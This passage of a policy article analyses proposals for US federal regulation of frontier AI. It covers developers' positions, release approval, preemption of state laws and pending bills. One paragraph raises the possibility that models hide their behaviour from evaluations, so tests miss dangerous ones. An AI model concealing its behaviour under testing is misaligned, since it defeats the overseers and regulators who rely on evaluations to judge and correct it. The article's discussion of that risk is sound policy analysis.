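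They would measure capability using perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. To calculate it, a tester takes the probability the model gave to each word that came next, averages the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, and raises *e* to the power of the result. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 10% would have a perplexity of 10, and at 20% it would have a perplexity of 5.

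Diario TI reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between developers and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. SB 1047's computing threshold had a similar weakness when OpenAI released o1. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. Amodei still welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick.

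Altman and Brockman make a good argument for shared limits. OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and they write that its September pause hurt its competitive position. If everyone had to meet the same standard, a careful developer would lose less by waiting. But Altman and Brockman don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the agreement. In the race game, a developer has a reason to be careful only if its rivals or a government can detect and punish carelessness.

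OpenAI's federal proposals would help detect risks through compulsory tests by CAISI. But as Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues point out in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (2026), OpenAI doesn't address whether CAISI should be able to halt a release. Without that power, a developer could still release a model that failed the tests and risk public backlash and legal action.

### Google, Microsoft and Meta

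Google prefers certification to a government veto. Pielemeier and colleagues explain that a developer would certify to Google's proposed industry body before releasing a significantly more capable model. The developer would know in advance what it had to do, and an official couldn't stop a model arbitrarily. But the developer would be vouching for itself, so the arrangement would work only as well as the later checks.

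In a 2023 policy paper, Microsoft proposed that a new regulator license both the release of powerful models and the data centres that train them. It also wanted developers to give notice of large training runs. Data centres are much harder to hide or copy than models, and licensing them could let a regulator act before a dangerous model existed.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects review before release. He argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could cost the United States its lead. He would instead give the government partly trained models and help from Meta's engineers during training. Officials would then have longer to prepare for a model's effects than if they first saw it just before launch. However, a partly trained model may lack the dangerous abilities of the finished one, and Meta could release the finished model even if officials objected.

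### Government standards, a ban or self-policing

Twenty organisations wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September to ask that the government, not AI companies, set binding and enforceable safety standards. Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Institute for Family Studies and the Future of Life Institute were among those that signed the letter, which ARI (2026) published. They argue that companies decide how far voluntary commitments go, and they want independent evaluations to be compulsory before developers use a model internally and before they release it. They don't ask for a particular regulator or limit.

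According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Representative Jayapal's plan would require AI companies worth $1 billion or more to have a charter from Congress to exist, and to get a new approval every ten years. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. They think no amount of care makes it acceptable to build something people can't control. Sanders compares the situation to a car heading for a cliff and says "you hit the brakes," whereas Amodei would slow development rather than stop it.

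There is a serious case for self-policing, which the Trump administration prefers. Companies know their models and can change a safeguard in days, while Congress may take years to change a statute. The White House Accord also came quickly, whereas Congress has yet to pass anything comparable. Trump also argues that strict rules could let China catch up. On 14 September he dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), and Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to him.

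The administration intervenes more than this suggests. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring official approval before a model is released would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

The table compares these positions. The last column includes "Courts" because companies in the United States can generally challenge a federal agency's final decision in court.

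| Position | Who sets the threshold? | Who decides about a model? | On what evidence? | What appeal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei's essay | Congress or an agency | The government, with licensed testers | Risk assessments and tests | Courts |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Congress | A federal judge, if the Department of Commerce asks | A foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or very large damage | Higher courts |
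| OpenAI's essay | Developers together | Left open | Perplexity, other tests and proof of safeguards | Left open |
| Google | An industry body under government supervision | The developer, by certifying its model | The body's standards | Probably the supervising agency |
| Microsoft in 2023 | A new regulator | The regulator, through licences | Tests required for the licence | Courts |
| Meta | Each developer | Each developer | Its own tests and any advice from officials | None needed |
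| September letter | Government | Government, by enforcing its standards | Independent evaluations | Courts |
| Sanders and Casar | Congress | Nobody, as the ban has no exceptions for safe models | Whether a system exceeds human abilities | Courts, on what the ban covers |
| Trump administration | Each developer | Each developer, officially | Internal controls, auditors and voluntary tests | None needed |

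### Would the rules favour the companies that ask for them?

Trump's adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to achieve regulatory capture. The suspicion is that large developers want rules they can afford to follow but smaller rivals can't. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that one of Anthropic's calls for a possible pause came days after it confidentially filed to go public.

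Cheaper rivals give the leading companies another motive to ask for a slowdown. Mozilla estimated in September that the best open models were just over four months behind the best closed American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, finds it suspicious that American developers asked to slow the frontier just as Chinese open models were undercutting them on price. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". Both also think the companies' fears are at least partly genuine.

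A rule can be good even if a company profits from it, so it's more useful to ask whom the rule would burden than who would profit. Baker Botts reports that Anthropic's proposal would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeded $1 billion. Most start-ups would be exempt. Among the companies covered, though, the burden would be heavier for the smaller ones. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be 4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million but 0.04% for one earning $50 billion.

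Advocates of open models object, more convincingly, that a regulator that can block releases will probably be stricter with models that nobody can recall, which helps companies that sell closed ones. This is bad for competition, but open and closed models do differ in risk. That advantage would be a good reason to keep closed developers from choosing the tests that open models must pass.

The companies could also use their influence to make the rules too weak. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with many of Amodei's principles but says that Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, the industry's October draft, which would restrict the government's power to block models. Amodei's essay came later, so he may have changed his mind, and he promises to make legislation based on his principles one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests that Congress write the strong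 bill and see whether Anthropic backs it, which would be a fair test.

Even strong rules may not change much if companies treat them as paperwork. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy separate. He thinks a developer could easily game a required risk report unless someone competent judged its content.

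### Would a halt let China catch up?

If America's lead is about four months, as Mozilla's estimate might suggest, a 90-day wait would take up about three-quarters of it, and repeating the wait for every generation of models could use up the whole lead. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei called his company's six-week delay very substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

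But this overstates what a developer would lose by waiting. It could still sell its new model during the wait and use it for anything except building better models. The four-month gap is between closed and open models, so we can infer little from it about the models Chinese companies keep private. Chinese developers may also slow down. Tom's Hardware relays a Reuters report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has set up a team to study the dangers of more capable systems.

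Amodei's main reply is that the government can slow China directly. He would block exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them, cut off China's remote access to data centres, and protect American model weights. OpenAI also supports the three export bills he has endorsed. If these measures widened America's lead, its companies could be more careful without falling behind. The measures' effect is uncertain, since companies can smuggle chips and China is trying to make its own.

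Security may matter more than speed for keeping the American lead over China. 80,000 Hours, which wants stronger AI policy, suggests in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that China may already be stealing American model weights. If so, China would also get the next model an American developer raced to build, and a halt until the developer had secured its weights could protect the lead. Competition with China is therefore a stronger argument against a long pause by one country than against a short halt to fix a specific weakness.

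### Could officials abuse the power?

An administration could block a company's model because it dislikes the company. The Department of Defense has already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Giving the power to an independent agency might not prevent this, because the president can remove the heads of such agencies. An official who could stop a model could also use that power as leverage to get a favour from its developer, even without blocking anything.

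Anthropic's draft bill guards against this by involving a judge and barring other agencies from suspending a model. Involving a judge takes time, since a company with a lot to lose would fight every request. When courts need to act faster, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, and the order normally expires within 14 days. Congress could similarly let an agency halt a model for two weeks on its own authority, then require it to persuade a judge to extend the halt.

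The current arrangement doesn't prevent abuse either. In June, the government used export controls against two of Anthropic's models although Congress hadn't written those controls to deal with unsafe AI. A narrow statute with published criteria might leave officials less freedom than they have now, if it also stopped them from using export controls and similar powers for the same purpose.

### Could an agency judge a model in time?

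Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think regulating models one at a time is bound to fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be. They warn that companies could continue as before, but with official approval.

Suppose that two models in every hundred are dangerous, and that an agency's tests catch 80% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flag 10% of the safe ones. Of every hundred models, the agency would flag about eleven, and nearly ten of those would be safe. That might be acceptable if a flag led to two weeks of closer testing, but if it led to a permanent ban, the agency would block many valuable products and soon lose political support.

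Westover and Sheffield's objection is more serious for models that hide their behaviour. The tests might catch far fewer than 80% of the dangerous ones, and nobody would know the true figure. Someone who expects this should prefer a general halt over testing individual models. But a ban on superintelligence also requires someone to judge which systems would exceed human abilities, preferably before a developer has trained one.

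The law also has to settle who gets the benefit of the doubt when a model's danger is uncertain. Suppose that blocking a model for 90 days costs society $10 billion, and that the delay would let its developer remove any chance that it would cause a $5 trillion disaster. The block is worthwhile if that chance is above 0.2%. A judge who required proof that a disaster was more likely than not would allow the block only if the chance was above 50%, which is 250 times that threshold.

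Anthropic's draft puts the burden of proof on the government, so a model goes ahead if the evidence is unclear. Under a licensing system, the developer has to make its case first, so unclear evidence delays the model. Licensing is safer when tests are poor, but it also gives officials more power to obstruct a company they dislike.

An agency could decide faster if it were already familiar with the model. Meta's offer of early access would help, as would embedded evaluators who had watched the training. The agency would also need enough people. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that a House draft from June would have given CAISI $300 million over three years. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs $1 million a year, so the whole sum would pay for 100 of them for three years, with nothing left for computers.

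### Should federal law override the states?

Federal preemption can work as a ceiling or a floor. Suppose a federal law requires an audit every year and Illinois requires one every six months. The Illinois rule is void if the federal law is a ceiling, but developers have to follow it as well if the federal law is a floor.

The industry mostly wants federal rules to be a ceiling that states can't exceed, because complying with many different state laws is expensive and could slow American companies down. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, Broadband Breakfast reports. Using its own assumptions, CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption.

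This argument is much weaker for catastrophic risk than for AI in general. Only California, New York and Illinois have frontier safety laws, and their requirements overlap a lot. States have acted while Congress hasn't, so a ceiling would replace their protections with federal ones that might be weaker. Amodei made a similar point in June 2025, when he called a proposed ten-year ban on state laws "too blunt", according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt' in NYT op-ed*.

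Anthropic's position has shifted since then. Its October draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Amodei's November essay again favours a federal minimum that states could exceed in most areas. OpenAI supports what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws that prepare the way for a national standard. The federal government would handle national security and highly technical reviews.

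The case for a single federal authority is stronger for stopping models than for audits or reports. A halt in one large state could disrupt a product that people use everywhere. An extra report to a second state costs a developer much less than a halt. If ten states could each stop a model, and each had an independent 2% chance of wrongly stopping a safe one, the chance that at least one would do so is about 18%.

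The politics have moved towards a federal floor, which would let states set stricter rules. The June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have imposed a three-year freeze on state laws governing how developers build models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. Labour unions, consumer groups and House Democrats opposed it, the Democrats within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In November, Trahan changed the related FRONTIER Act so that stronger state laws would survive. Each new state law may also make a federal ceiling harder to achieve, as Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom argued in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

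### Where the federal bills stand

Three of the main proposals in early December would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up an evaluation system and let the government block dangerous models. The table compares these proposals with two other drafts.

| Proposal | Main backers | How the government could stop a model | Stronger state laws | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
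| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | By refusing the approval a developer needs before release | Survive | New bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | By blocking a dangerous model | Survive | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Lori Trahan | By blocking a dangerous model | Survive | Revision of a July bill |
| Senate draft of September | Senate negotiators | By blocking an unsafe model | Overridden | No vote before the election |
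| Anthropic's draft | Anthropic | By asking a federal judge | Some overridden | Private draft |

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also have given developers a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the most supportive developer in the Senate Commerce Committee's talks that month, but that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the result would let the industry police itself.

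Senator Maria Cantwell, who may lead the Commerce Committee from January, published her own framework in October. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write the safety standards, and auditors would verify that developers met them before release. The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* supports the choice of NIST because its standards are usually voluntary and it updates them with industry's help. That advantage would shrink if developers had to pass an audit against the standards.

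Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then have 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, according to Lau and colleagues. If they all voted for a bill, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes required to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto by Trump, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House.

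Four Republican senators seem within reach. Maloy, who co-wrote the SAFE AI Act, is a Republican, and 80,000 Hours cites polling in which almost 80% of Republicans want AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. Overriding a veto looks much harder. Supporters could instead attach popular measures to a bill Congress has to pass, such as the yearly defence bill, as they are already trying to do with the chip export controls. That may work for rules on protecting model weights or reporting incidents. A general power to stop models is more controversial, and Trump could still veto the whole bill.
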